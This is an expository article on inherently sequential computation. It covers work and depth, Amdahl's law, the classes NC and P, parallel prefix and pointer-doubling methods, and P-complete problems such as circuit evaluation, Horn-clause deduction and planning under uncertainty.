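# Inherently Sequential Computation and the Limits of Parallel Reasoning

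## Work, depth and the number of workers

Parallel computing splits a computation among several workers that carry out its steps at the same time. A worker can be a processor or a reasoner, meaning a person or one run of a language model. Splitting helps a great deal with some problems and very little with others. This raises the question of whether many reasoners working side by side can replace one that thinks for longer, or whether a reasoner must reach some conclusions one step after another. Developers of language models face this question when they decide whether to use computing power for more copies of a model or for longer thinking by one copy. It also bears on arguments about what a superintelligent system could do that a large group of ordinary reasoners could not.

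Two calculations show the extremes of how much extra workers can help. One worker adding a column of a million numbers makes 999,999 additions, one after another. But the total does not depend on the order of the additions, so half a million workers can each add one pair, a quarter of a million can then add the results in pairs, and so on until a single number remains after 20 rounds. The other calculation starts with a number, squares it, adds 3, divides by some large fixed number and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the result, a million times over. As written, this calculation leaves a second worker nothing to do, because nobody can start round 500 before somebody has finished round 499. A faster method may exist, and much of the theory concerns whether one does.

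### Work and depth

The work of a computation is the total number of steps done by all workers. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding the column takes 999,999 steps of work and has a depth of 20. The repeated squaring has a work of a million and a depth of a million, counting each round as one step.

Both quantities set a floor under the time. A team of *p* workers does at most *p* steps at once, so it needs at least work/*p*. And no team, however large, finishes in less time than the depth. In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that a team can always come close to these floors: the time on *p* workers is at most

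work/*p* + depth.

The proof takes a few lines. Imagine first that workers are unlimited, so that the computation runs in as many rounds as its depth, with some number of steps *s* in each round. Now give the same rounds to *p* workers. A round of *s* steps takes them *s*/*p*, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up costs less than one unit of time in each round, so over the whole computation it costs less than the depth, and the rest adds up to work/*p*. (Brent's own statement is slightly sharper, with work minus depth in place of work.)

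Take a job with 1,000,000 steps of work and a depth of 1,000.

| Workers | Time at least | Time at most (Brent) | Speed-up over one worker, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 999 |

The first hundred workers are nearly all put to good use. Returns fall away at around 1,000 workers, which is the work divided by the depth, and going from 10,000 workers to a million saves less than a tenth of the remaining time. Brent's bound leaves out the time workers spend fetching data and communicating with one another, which matters a good deal for both people and machines.

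Depth in this sense is a property of a method, and the same problem can have a deep method and a shallow one. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, give sorting as an example. The obvious method is to divide *n* items among the workers, let each worker sort its share, and then merge the sorted lists in pairs. One worker does the last merge alone, which takes about *n* steps, so adding workers beyond roughly log *n* hardly reduces the time. Another method assigns one worker to every pair of items. Each worker records which of its two items is larger, and the workers then add up the records for each item in a tree, which gives the item's place in the final order. This takes time proportional to log *n* but requires *n*² workers, or a trillion workers for a million items.

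If an answer depends on all *n* of its inputs and each step combines two things, Brent's fan-in argument shows that any method needs at least log₂ *n* steps, however many workers it uses. The 20 rounds for the column of numbers are therefore the fewest possible. Much higher lower bounds are hard to prove.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers often describe the same limit by the share of a job that has to run serially. If that share is *s*, the speed-up on *p* workers is 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*), which approaches 1/*s* as *p* grows. *Moore's Law*, a course page from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, gives this limit as 1/(1 − P), where P is the share that workers can divide. With a serial share of 5%, the speed-up is 6.9 on ten workers, 16.8 on a hundred and 19.6 on a thousand, and it cannot exceed 20 on any number. In terms of depth, a serial share of 5% means that at least one step in twenty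 lies on a single chain, so work divided by depth is at most 20.

The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer then at IBM, though the paper in which Amdahl (1967) argued for it contains no equations. He observed that about 40% of the instructions executed by the programs of his day went on managing data, and that this part looked sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve this share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Halving it to 20% caps the speed-up at 5, and cutting it to a third, about 13%, caps it at 7.5. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times. He concluded that effort spent on high parallel rates is wasted unless sequential rates improve by very nearly the same magnitude. He also estimated that, because of coordination, two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver about 1.8 times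 its performance.

Amdahl's cap applies to a job of fixed size, which is the main objection to using it as a general argument against large teams. Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours, of which 5 are serial. A hundred workers finish it in just under 6 hours. If they instead take on a hundred times as much of the divisible part, they finish in 100 hours what would take one worker 9,505, a speed-up of 95. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, made the general point that scaled problems shrink the serial share to a negligible level. Both calculations are correct. The second is useful when the goal is more results, but the first still applies to anyone waiting for one particular result, because the 5 serial hours remain.

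### Circuits, P and NC

Proving something about every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of, requires an exact model of a parallel machine. The usual model is the circuit, a network of simple gates without loops. Each gate takes one or two bits and outputs one. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The number of gates measures the work, and the length of the longest path from an input to an output is the depth. To test whether *n* bits are all 1, a first layer of *n*/2 AND gates takes the bits in pairs, a second layer of *n*/4 gates takes the results in pairs, and so on, for a depth of log₂ *n*. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length. Theorists usually also require the family to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can generate every circuit in it. This prevents the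 circuits from having answers that are hard to compute built into them.

The model leaves out wire lengths, power and much else. These omissions matter less for the broad questions than one might expect, because most models of parallel machines can simulate one another with only a polynomial increase in time and hardware, as Greenlaw and colleagues explain.

Polynomial growth means growth no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Greenlaw and colleagues use an invented design problem to illustrate why theorists treat polynomial growth as the limit of feasible computation. For a specification of 15,000 words, a method that takes *n*³ steps finishes in about a month. Another method, which searches through all 2^(*n*/150) possible designs at one design per microsecond, takes about 10¹⁶ years. The class P consists of the problems that one worker can solve in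 polynomial time. A feasible number of workers is likewise one that grows at most polynomially with *n*.

NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of workers can solve in time that grows as a fixed power of log *n*, where *n* is the input size. Stephen Cook named it "Nick's class" after Nicholas Pippenger, who had studied circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth. For an input of a million bits, log₂ *n* is about 20, so (log *n*)² is about 400 steps, while one worker needs a million steps just to read the input. Time on *p* workers is never less than the best serial time divided by *p*, so cutting polynomial time down this far takes at least a polynomial number of workers.

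Both halves of the definition are open to dispute. Greenlaw and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists reject the allowance of polynomially many workers, because extra hardware must be bought and connected, whereas a longer computation only requires waiting. The definition also judges speed by how running time grows as *n* increases, not by the time taken at a particular size. At *n* = 1,000,000, a method with time (log *n*)³ counts as fast even though it takes about 8,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for a method with time √*n*, which doesn't count as fast.

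Below NC lie several smaller classes. In the order of the table, each contains the ones above it.

| Class | Resources | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Polynomial-size circuits of constant depth; AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | Are all the input bits 1? |
| TC0 | The same, with majority gates as well | Are more than half of the input bits 1? |
| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, depth proportional to log *n* | Is a given logical formula true for given values? |
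| L | One worker with very little memory | Is a network that consists of separate rings in fact a single ring? |
| NL | The same, with guessing | Can one get from A to B along one-way streets? |
| NC | Polynomial-size circuits, depth a fixed power of log *n* | Is the determinant of a matrix zero? |
| P | One worker, polynomial time | What does a given circuit put out for given inputs? |

L is the class of problems that one worker can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*, which is enough to store a few positions in the input. NL is defined the same way, except that the worker may guess, and the answer is yes if some sequence of guesses leads to yes.

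These two classes limit memory rather than depth, but problems that need so little memory also have shallow methods. For the one-way streets, the method starts by listing every pair of places that a single street joins. It then finds the pairs joined by a route of at most two streets, then at most four, then eight, and so on. After about log₂ *n* doublings, the list includes every pair that any route joins. Each doubling is a matrix multiplication, which many workers can do in time proportional to log *n*, so the whole method takes time proportional to (log *n*)².

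The problems in the NC1 and P rows, evaluating a formula and evaluating a circuit, are nearly the same. The difference is that each intermediate result feeds exactly one later step in a formula but may feed many in a circuit. Buss, Cook and colleagues (1992), in *An Optimal Parallel Algorithm for Formula Evaluation*, showed that evaluating formulas is complete for NC1, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Evaluating circuits is P-complete, meaning that a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Cook and McKenzie (1987) proved that the problem about rings in the L row is also complete for its class.

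Theorists have proved that TC0 is larger than AC0, but they have not proved that any other class in the table is smaller than the one above it. The proof shows that AC0 circuits, which have constant depth and use AND and OR gates, cannot tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. Krötzsch (2019), in *Circuits and Parallel Computation*, reports that most experts believe NC is smaller than P, but that nobody knows. He adds that nobody has even shown that NC1 is smaller than the polynomial hierarchy, which contains all of P and many problems that seem far harder.

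### Four claims about serial problems

People who call a task "serial" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim of inherent sequentiality is that the only known method is serial. This becomes false as soon as someone finds a parallel method, for instance by replacing merging with the ranking of pairs. Failing to split up an existing procedure is weak evidence that a problem is inherently sequential, because the fast parallel method, where there is one, often looks nothing like the serial one. Greenlaw and colleagues reported in 1995 that compilers which parallelise programs automatically usually sped them up by a factor of 5 to 10, and rarely by 50. Yet researchers had by then found highly parallel algorithms for many problems in P, and many of these were strikingly different from the good serial algorithms.

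A much stronger claim is that no method, known or unknown, is fast with a feasible number of workers. Greenlaw and colleagues call a problem in P "inherently sequential" if this is true of it, meaning that it lies outside NC. They knew of no problem that had been proved inherently sequential, and such a proof today would show that NC does not equal P. As of 1995, the best general methods for speeding up arbitrary serial programs with a feasible number of workers gave only constant-factor speedups.

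Whether a problem can stay slow with any number of workers, as some people claim, depends on what the workers may do. For a yes-or-no question about *n* bits, one can make a table with a row for each of the 2^*n* possible inputs and check all the rows against the actual input at once. If AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, the depth is a small constant. With two-input gates it is about *n* + log₂ *n*, since checking a row takes log₂ *n* layers and combining the rows takes *n* more. A hundred bits would need about 107 layers and more than 10³⁰ rows. Krötzsch gives the depth as order log *n*, which is too low for two-input gates.

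The count above also ignores the work of filling in the table beforehand. If the workers must build their own tables, the known gains are smaller. Greenlaw and colleagues describe a simulation by Dymond and Tompa that turns *T* serial steps on a simple one-worker machine into time proportional to √*T*. The workers first compute, for every situation the machine might be in, which situation it will be in √*T* steps later. They then look up √*T* such jumps in a row. A million-step job would shrink to a few thousand steps, but the number of workers grows at least exponentially in √*T*, which here is 1,000. It is also open whether unlimited workers that build their own tables could solve every problem in P in time bounded by a power of log *n*. Proofs that no number of workers is enough therefore restrict the workers in some way, for example by letting them use a function only as a black box whose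 outputs they can request.

The last claim is that information from outside the computation arrives only in order. A doctor who sets each week's dose by the patient's response to the last one cannot finish a ten-week course in a day, however much help she has. Her colleagues could work out in advance what to do after each possible response, which would save her thinking time but would not make the responses arrive sooner. A proof that NC equals P would not make them arrive sooner either. Conversely, a long wait for data does not show that the reasoning about the data is deep, since a hundred workers might be able to split up the analysis after each response and finish it in minutes.

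## Tasks that look serial but can be done in parallel

Some tasks that people naturally do as one long chain of steps can also be done in a few parallel rounds. For example, someone keeping a running total in a chequebook works out each balance from the one before. Adding *n* entries in a tree gives the final balance in log₂ *n* rounds, but the intermediate balances seem to need the whole chain.

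*Data Parallel Algorithms* (Hillis and Steele, 1986) describes a method that finds every balance in the same log₂ *n* rounds. Each entry has its own worker. In round 1, every worker adds the value one place back to its own. In round 2 it adds the value now held two places back, in round 3 the value four places back, and so on. A worker's value therefore covers two consecutive entries after one round, four after two and eight after three, until it reaches the start of the list. For 1,024 entries this takes 10 rounds. On the Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 small processors, a running count across all the processors took about 200 microseconds.

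The method does 9,217 additions for 1,024 entries, where one worker would do 1,023. In *Parallel Prefix Computation* (1980), Ladner and Fischer showed that most of the extra additions are unnecessary. They start with a method that splits the list in half, finds the running totals of both halves at the same time, and then adds the last total of the first half to every total in the second. Repeated at every level, this takes 5,120 additions. To save more, they handle the first half differently, adding its entries in neighbouring pairs, finding the running totals of the pair sums, and filling in each missing total with one more addition. Some of these totals arrive a round later, but the last one does not, and the second half needs only that one. The improved method still takes 10 rounds but does only 3,487 additions. For *n* entries, the count stays below 4*n*.

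Both methods rely on only one property of addition, which is that it is associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). A worker can therefore combine entries 500 and 501 before anyone knows the total of the first 499. Only the grouping of the entries changes, not their order, so the approach also works for other associative operations in which order matters. Hillis and Steele used it to multiply long chains of matrices.

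### Carries in addition

Adding two long numbers on paper is also a chain, since the carry into each column depends on the column to its right. But each column's own two digits determine how it handles a carry. If they add up to 10 or more, the column always sends a carry to the left (type M, for "makes"). If they add up to 8 or less, it never does (type S, for "stops"). If they add up to 9, it sends a carry only if it receives one (type P, for "passes").

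Two neighbouring columns together also behave like an M, an S or a P. If the left column is M or S, the pair behaves like the left column. If the left column is P, the pair behaves like the right one. This rule for combining labels is associative, so the workers can apply the method for running totals to the labels. Take 47,216,385 + 12,783,648:

| Column, counted from the right | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
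|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4+1 | 7+2 | 2+7 | 1+8 | 6+3 | 3+6 | 8+4 | 5+8 |
| Label at the start | S | P | P | P | P | P | M | M |
| After round 1 (one column back) | S | P | P | P | P | M | M | M |
| After round 2 (two columns back) | S | P | P | M | M | M | M | M |
| After round 3 (four columns back) | S | M | M | M | M | M | M | M |

In rounds 1, 2 and 3, each column labelled P takes the label that the column one, two or four places to its right, respectively, had at the end of the previous round. After round 3, the columns labelled M send a carry and the others do not, so all the columns can finish at the same time. Column 8 adds 4 + 1 + 1 and writes 6, columns 3 to 7 each add 9 + 1 and write 0, and columns 1 and 2 both write 3. The answer is 60,000,033. On paper, the carry from column 2 would pass through five columns in turn before reaching column 8.

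Ladner and Fischer do the same in binary, with two bits per column in place of the three letters. Their circuit for adding two 64-bit numbers has 632 gates in 14 layers. A circuit that passes the carry from column to column, through two gates per column, needs about 128 layers. Engineers already had a fast adder, the carry-lookahead circuit, which seemed to depend on special features of carrying. Ladner and Fischer believed one version of their general construction was essentially that circuit.

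### Machines with few states

Computing the carry in addition is one example of running a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The current state and the symbol being read determine the next state. When adding two numbers, the symbols are pairs of digits and the two states are "carry" and "no carry". Finding the state after a million symbols seems to require a million steps in order.

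Ladner and Fischer turn each symbol into a table that lists the next state for every possible current state. Looking up one table's results in the next gives a table for both symbols that is no bigger than the originals. Combining tables is associative, so the workers can do it in any grouping. For an automaton with *s* states, the depth is about (1 + log₂ *s*) × log₂ *n* plus a constant. With 8 states and a million symbols, that is about 80 layers plus the constant.

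Hillis and Steele apply this to lexing, the first step of a compiler, which splits a program's text into words, numbers and symbols. Whether a character is inside a quotation depends on all the quotation marks before it, so a processor that starts in the middle of the file can't determine whether its first character is inside one. But there are only two possibilities, so the processor can work through its part of the file for both and discard the wrong result once the state at the start of that part is known.

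The work this method requires grows with the number of states, which doubles with each additional bit of memory, so a thousand bits would give 2^1,000 cases to try. Greenlaw and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why problems in the class L, which need working memory proportional to log *n*, have fast parallel methods. A machine with that little memory has only polynomially many possible states, so the workers can try every state that might hold at the midpoint and do both halves of the computation at the same time.

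Associativity alone is not enough, because doing one step after another is always associative, whatever the steps are. Several steps together also need a short description that workers can combine quickly with others. Suppose a savings account grows by some factor each year and then receives a deposit. If one year multiplies the balance by *a* and adds *b*, and the next multiplies by *c* and adds *d*, the two years together multiply it by *ca* and add *cb* + *d*. Two numbers can describe any number of years, so a million years take 20 rounds of combining, even if the rates and deposits all differ.

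The other calculation from the previous section, which squares a number, adds 3 and keeps a remainder, does not simplify like this. Ignoring the remainder, one round gives *x*² + 3 and two rounds give *x*⁴ + 6*x*² + 12. Each further round doubles the highest power, and after ten rounds the formula has 513 terms. This rules out one way of finding a shallow method, but it doesn't prove that no other way exists.

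Greenlaw and colleagues looked at which kinds of serial machine can be converted automatically into a parallel version that is fast and uses a feasible number of workers. Apart from finite automata, the machines they describe all have a tight limit on some resource, such as memory or how often they can reverse direction while reading the tape. Loosening the limit to a polynomial one produces machines that can solve every problem in P, and the known parallel methods are then no longer fast.

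### Lists and networks

Hillis and Steele describe finding the end of a linked list as another problem that looks inherently serial. Each item holds the only record of where the next one is, so one worker needs 1,023 hops to get from the first of 1,024 items to the last.

The parallel method is called pointer doubling. Each item gets a worker, which starts with the location of the next item. In every round, each worker looks up the location held by the worker it points to and copies it. Workers point 2 items ahead after the first round, then 4, then 8, and those that reach the end stay there. After 10 rounds, every worker points to the last item. If the workers also add up the distances in each round, each one learns its position in the list.

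Doubling works because all the links can be read from the start. The worker at item 500 can look up its neighbour's link without waiting for another worker to reach it from item 1. If each link becomes readable only after the previous one has been followed, doubling cannot begin. Two parties who each hold half of the links may need many rounds of messages to follow them.

In a network of one-way streets, a place can have many onward links, so a single pointer is not enough. The doubling method from the previous section instead squares a matrix of 0s and 1s, which starts with a 1 for each pair of places joined by a single street and for each place paired with itself. To square the matrix, the workers check, for each pair of places *i* and *j*, whether some place *k* exists such that *i* reaches *k* and *k* reaches *j*. For 1,000 places, 10 squarings cover every possible route. Each squaring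 takes one layer of AND gates, with one gate for every choice of *i*, *j* and *k*, and then 10 layers of OR gates, so the total depth is 110.

The total work is about 20 billion gates. In a network of 5,000 streets, one worker who explores outwards from the starting point and looks at each street once needs only about 5,000 steps. A million workers sharing the 20 billion gates would need at least 20,000 steps, more than the single worker needs. This method counts in theory as fast and feasible, but at this size it isn't worthwhile without many millions of workers.

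### Parallel time and memory

Pointer doubling also speeds up programs that have nothing to do with lists. In *Parallelism in Random Access Machines* (1978), Fortune and Wyllie applied it to programs that use little memory. Such a program has a limited number of possible situations, each consisting of the contents of its memory and its current place in the code. Fortune and Wyllie assign a worker to every situation, and each worker computes which situation comes next. The situations and their successors form linked lists, and doubling finds the end of the list that begins at the program's actual starting point.

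Suppose a program's entire state fits into 30 bits. The program then has about a billion possible states and may run for up to a billion steps. A billion workers, one for each state, can find its final state in 30 rounds by doubling the number of steps they look ahead in each round. In general, a program that uses *S* units of memory has a parallel version that takes time proportional to *S*, however long the original runs, but the number of workers it needs grows exponentially in *S*.

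Fortune and Wyllie also proved that, in the opposite direction, one worker can use memory proportional to *T*² to reproduce a parallel computation that takes time *T*, by recomputing each value whenever it needs it instead of storing it. On their model, therefore, neither parallel time nor serial memory grows faster than the square of the other. The parallel computation thesis, which Chandra and Stockmeyer put forward in 1976, is the claim that something similar holds for every reasonable parallel machine. In the lecture notes *The Parallel Computation Thesis*, Bruda (2023) points out that it is a conjecture and not a theorem, since nobody has defined "reasonable". The thesis allows the number of workers to be exponential in the running time, but not unlimited. With unlimited workers, the previous section's table of all possible inputs would answer in constant time even questions that need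 a great deal of memory.

The thesis restates a question that the previous section left open, whether very large teams that build their own tables could solve every problem in P in time bounded by a power of log *n*. On Fortune and Wyllie's model, this is the same as asking whether every problem in P can be solved with memory bounded by a power of log *n*. Bruda reports the conjecture that some problems in P need more. He concludes that P-complete problems can at best be solved in polynomial parallel time, and that this would be no better than solving them serially. But cutting the time from *n*³ steps to *n* would be a large gain, even though both are polynomial.

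### Speeding up any computation

Computations that use a lot of memory also have faster parallel versions, but these need far more hardware. One version looks up the answer in a table of all inputs, so its depth depends on the number of input bits and not on how long the original computation runs. But if each worker fills in one row by running the original computation on that row's input, preparing the table takes as long as answering the question directly. The table then saves time only if it is used to answer many questions, or if the preparation time is not counted.

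Dymond and Tompa's 1985 simulation, which reduces *T* serial steps to about √*T* parallel ones, avoids this by tabulating only stretches of √*T* steps. Their result concerns Turing machines, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on long tapes, one cell at a time. In √*T* steps, such a machine can reach only cells within √*T* places of where it started, so what it does depends only on its internal state and the contents of those cells. The table therefore needs only one row for each combination of the two.

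Even so, for a million-step computation, the cells within reach hold at least 1,000 symbols, so the method needs at least 2^1,000 workers, a 302-digit number.

If gates can take only two inputs, the known gain is smaller. Greenlaw and colleagues report that Paterson and Valiant proved that any circuit with *T* gates has an equivalent of depth proportional to *T*/log *T*. Their method splits the computation into an earlier and a later half. If few results pass from the earlier half to the later one, the new circuit computes both halves at once, running the later half for every possible value of those results. If many pass, it computes the halves one after the other, which takes less time because each half has fewer internal connections. For a million gates, the depth falls by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants, but the number of gates grows exponentially in *T*/log *T*.

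In Dymond and Tompa's faster result, the parallel workers have a more flexible memory than the serial machine's tapes, which might explain part of the speed-up. Mak (1993), in *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?*, ruled this out as a general explanation. He proved speed-ups that grow with *T* for several types of machine whose serial and parallel versions use the same kind of memory, including one with random access.

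A recent theorem strengthens the link with memory. Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed in the 1970s that a Turing machine that runs for *t* steps never needs more memory than about *t*/log *t*. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, reduced this bound to about √(*t* log *t*). For a trillion steps, again ignoring constants, the bound falls from roughly 25 billion units to 6 million.

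Williams cuts the computation into blocks of *b* steps. The result of a block is the contents of the tape it used, about *b* bits, and it depends on the results of only a few earlier blocks. Tracing these dependencies back from the last block gives a tree with about *t*/*b* levels. Evaluating the tree directly stores about *b* bits at every level, or *t* bits altogether, which saves no space. Williams instead uses a method James Cook and Ian Mertz found in 2024, which reuses one workspace of about *b* bits at all the levels and stores only about log *b* additional bits for each. The total is about *b* + (*t*/*b*) log *b*, which is smallest when *b* is about √(*t* log *t*).

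Combining this with Fortune and Wyllie's list of situations gives a parallel time of about √(*t* log *t*) for any computation of *t* steps on a Turing machine. This is slightly slower than the √*t* that Dymond and Tompa had already achieved, so Williams's theorem adds no speed when workers are unlimited. But it also saves memory, which Dymond and Tompa's result does not, because Fortune and Wyllie's conversion of parallel time into memory squares the amount and turns √*t* back into *t*.

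Among machines with random access to memory, the theorem covers only those whose pattern of reading and writing is easy to work out in advance. For circuits of two-input gates, *T*/log *T* is still the best known general depth. The simulation is extremely slow, because it recomputes the same blocks many times and takes time exponential in *b* at a single node of the tree. Williams found the result very surprising, since researchers seem to have commonly believed for decades that such a large saving of memory was impossible, and some had built theorems on that assumption. The result gives reason for some caution about other conjectures supported mainly by the fact that nobody has found a better method.

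None of these general speed-ups would help a real team. They are still subject to Brent's lower limit, which says that the time is at least the total work divided by the number of workers. Dymond and Tompa's method does more than 2^1,000 steps of work to replace a million serial ones, so it beats a single worker only with about 2^980 workers or more. Still, because these speed-ups exist, it is wrong to say that no number of workers could shorten a long computation on these machines, unless the workers may use some function only as a black box or must wait for data from outside. It could still be true that no feasible number of workers could do it much faster.

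## P-completeness and the meaning of "inherently sequential"

Nobody can yet prove that a problem in P has no fast parallel method, so theorists compare problems with one another instead. The P-complete problems are those in P that are at least as hard to speed up in parallel as every other problem in P. Researchers who call a problem "inherently sequential" usually mean that it is P-complete. The phrase became common after John Reif published *Depth-first Search is Inherently Sequential* in 1985. In 1995, Greenlaw and colleagues listed about 140 P-complete problems, or closer to 500 counting all the variants.

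### Parallel reductions

A reduction is a way of solving one problem by using a procedure that solves another. *Parallel complexity theory* (Tvrdik, 1999) gives the example of finding the maximum flow through a network of pipes, which is the largest amount that can pass from one given point to another when each pipe has a limited capacity. Suppose the workers have a procedure that only answers questions such as "Is the fifth binary digit of the maximum flow a 1?" They can still find the whole number by adding up the capacities of the pipes that leave the starting point, to learn how many digits the answer can have, and then asking about all the digits at once.

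A reduction from problem A to problem B solves A using a procedure for B. To compare how hard the two problems are to speed up in parallel, the reduction must be fast with a feasible number of workers, not counting the time the procedure takes. If the reduction could take polynomial time on one worker, it could solve A by itself and then call the procedure on a trivial input, so the comparison would mean nothing. When the reduction is fast, any fast parallel method for B gives one for A, so B is at least as hard to speed up as A.

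A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every problem in P has a fast parallel reduction to it. Only the first few proofs had to cover every problem in P directly. To show that a new problem in P is P-complete, theorists now reduce a known P-complete problem to it. The direction of this reduction is easy to reverse by mistake. A proof that planning is P-complete must reduce a known P-complete problem, such as circuit evaluation, to planning. Reducing planning to circuit evaluation would only show that planning is no harder than circuit evaluation.

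### Evaluating a circuit

Most of these proofs start from the circuit value problem, which is to determine what a given circuit outputs for given inputs. The circuit in the table has 12 NAND gates and four inputs, *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d*. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

| Layer | Inputs of each gate | Values if *d* = 1 | Values if *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
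| 1 | *a* and *b*; *b* and *c*; *c* and *d* | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Gates 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 of layer 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | Gates 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 1 and 3 of layer 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Gates 1 and 2, 2 and 3 of layer 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 5 | Both gates of layer 4 | 0 | 1 |

One worker needs 12 steps. Three workers need five rounds, one for each layer, and a fourth doesn't help as long as they evaluate the circuit gate by gate. Changing *d* flips the output, although it changes only one gate in layer 3. Changing *b* to 1 while *d* is 1 changes five gates but not the output. Both results are hard to see from the wiring without working through the layers.

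A circuit this narrow does have a shortcut. Each layer has at most three gates, so it can hold at most eight combinations of values. The workers can therefore treat the layers as the steps of a finite automaton and combine them in pairs, as in the previous section.

Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that the circuit value problem is P-complete. His proof, as Greenlaw and colleagues present it, takes a Turing machine that solves any given problem in P and turns its run into a circuit. A machine that runs for *t* steps can reach at most *t* + 1 cells of its tape, so its run can be recorded in a grid with a row for each time step and a column for each cell. Each box uses a fixed number of bits to record the symbol in that cell at that time, whether the machine is at that cell, and if so, its internal state.

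The machine moves at most one cell per step, so the contents of a box depend only on three boxes in the row above, the one for the same cell and the ones for its two neighbours. A small group of gates can compute the new contents from these three, and the same group works for every box. For a machine that runs for 1,000 steps, the circuit consists of about a million copies of the group. The machine's answer appears in the last row.

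The workers who carry out the reduction only write down the circuit, without running the machine. A copy's place in the grid determines its wiring, so they can write all the copies at the same time. The problem's input appears only in the top row. The long chain of steps arises in evaluating the circuit, because the gates for row 500 need the results of row 499. A row of 1,001 cells has more than 2^1,000 possible contents, far too many for the tables that work for narrow circuits.

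Greenlaw and colleagues show that the problem stays P-complete even if the circuits have only NAND gates, or only AND and OR gates. It also stays P-complete for planar circuits, which can be drawn without crossing wires, because a small group of gates can replace each crossing. That group needs NOT gates, however, and fast parallel methods exist for planar circuits with only AND and OR gates.

### Deduction, optimisation and planning

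Suppose a reasoner has a list of facts and a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and wants to know whether a certain statement follows. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses. One worker can solve the problem in polynomial time by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions hold until nothing new appears.

To show that this kind of deduction is P-complete, the workers turn a circuit into rules. For each gate they introduce two statements, "the gate gives 1" and "the gate gives 0". A NAND gate with inputs *x* and *y* then becomes three rules:

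- If *x* is 0, the gate gives 1.
- If *y* is 0, the gate gives 1.
- If *x* is 1 and *y* is 1, the gate gives 0.

The 12 gates in the table give 36 rules, and the four inputs give four facts. Deciding whether "the last gate gives 1" follows from these rules and facts is the same as evaluating the circuit. The workers can write the rules for all the gates in parallel, so the reduction is fast.

If every rule has only one condition, deduction is easy to speed up. A rule such as "if A, then B" is a one-way link from A to B, so the workers only have to check whether a chain of links leads from a known fact to the statement, which the doubling method does quickly. Allowing rules with two conditions makes the problem P-complete. A conclusion then needs both conditions, and each may require a long derivation of its own.

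Unification is another problem from logic. Given two expressions containing variables, the problem is to decide whether some choice of values for the variables makes them identical. Programs that prove theorems use unification to decide whether a general statement applies to a particular case. Take *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)) and *f*(*h*(*y*), *g*(*h*(*a*))), where *x* and *y* are variables. Comparing the first parts shows that *x* has to be *h*(*y*). Comparing the second parts shows that *y* has to be *a*, but only once this value of *x* is known. In large expressions, such consequences can form long chains, and Dwork, Kanellakis and Mitchell proved in 1984 that unification is P-complete. If only one of the two expressions contains variables, the problem is in NC, because the workers can read off each variable's value wherever it occurs and check that the copies agree.

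Linear programming is the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as a profit, under linear inequality constraints. It is P-complete because inequalities can simulate gates. For an AND gate with inputs *u* and *v* and output *w*, the constraints are 0 ≤ *w* ≤ 1, *w* ≤ *u*, *w* ≤ *v*, and *w* ≥ *u* + *v* − 1. If *u* and *v* are both 1, the last constraint forces *w* to be 1. If either is 0, *w* must be 0.

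For maximum flow, the P-complete question is whether the maximum flow is at least a given amount. The proof relies on very large capacities, which double from gate to gate and reach about 2^100 for a circuit of 100 gates. When the capacities are small, fast randomized parallel algorithms exist.

Finding the exact flow has a fast parallel reduction to asking whether the flow reaches a given amount, because that question is P-complete. For each digit of the answer, the workers can turn the calculation of that digit into a circuit and the circuit into a new network. They can then ask one question per digit, all at the same time. Tvrdik instead concludes that a highly parallel reduction is unlikely, because the obvious method of repeatedly halving the range of possible values makes each question depend on the previous answer.

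Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning under uncertainty is P-complete. They studied Markov decision processes, in which a planner makes a decision in each state, and that decision determines the cost of the step and the probabilities of the next states. The problem is to decide whether some plan has an expected cost of zero.

The reduction turns each gate of an AND/OR circuit into a state, and the planner starts at the output gate. At an OR gate, the planner chooses which of the gate's two inputs to move to. At an AND gate, a coin toss decides. Ending at a circuit input of 0 has a cost of 1, and ending at an input of 1 has no cost. The planner can guarantee reaching an input of 1, and so achieve an expected cost of zero, exactly when the circuit outputs 1. If every decision has a certain result, the problem is to find a minimum-cost path, which is in NC.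 With uncertainty, a plan has to work for both results of a toss, just as a conclusion in deduction needs both of its conditions to hold.

### Speed-ups that remain possible

These proofs show only that deduction and planning need a long chain of steps if any problem in P does. Nobody has found a fast parallel method for any of the problems on the list, although they come from many different fields, and this gives some support to the conjecture that NC is smaller than P.

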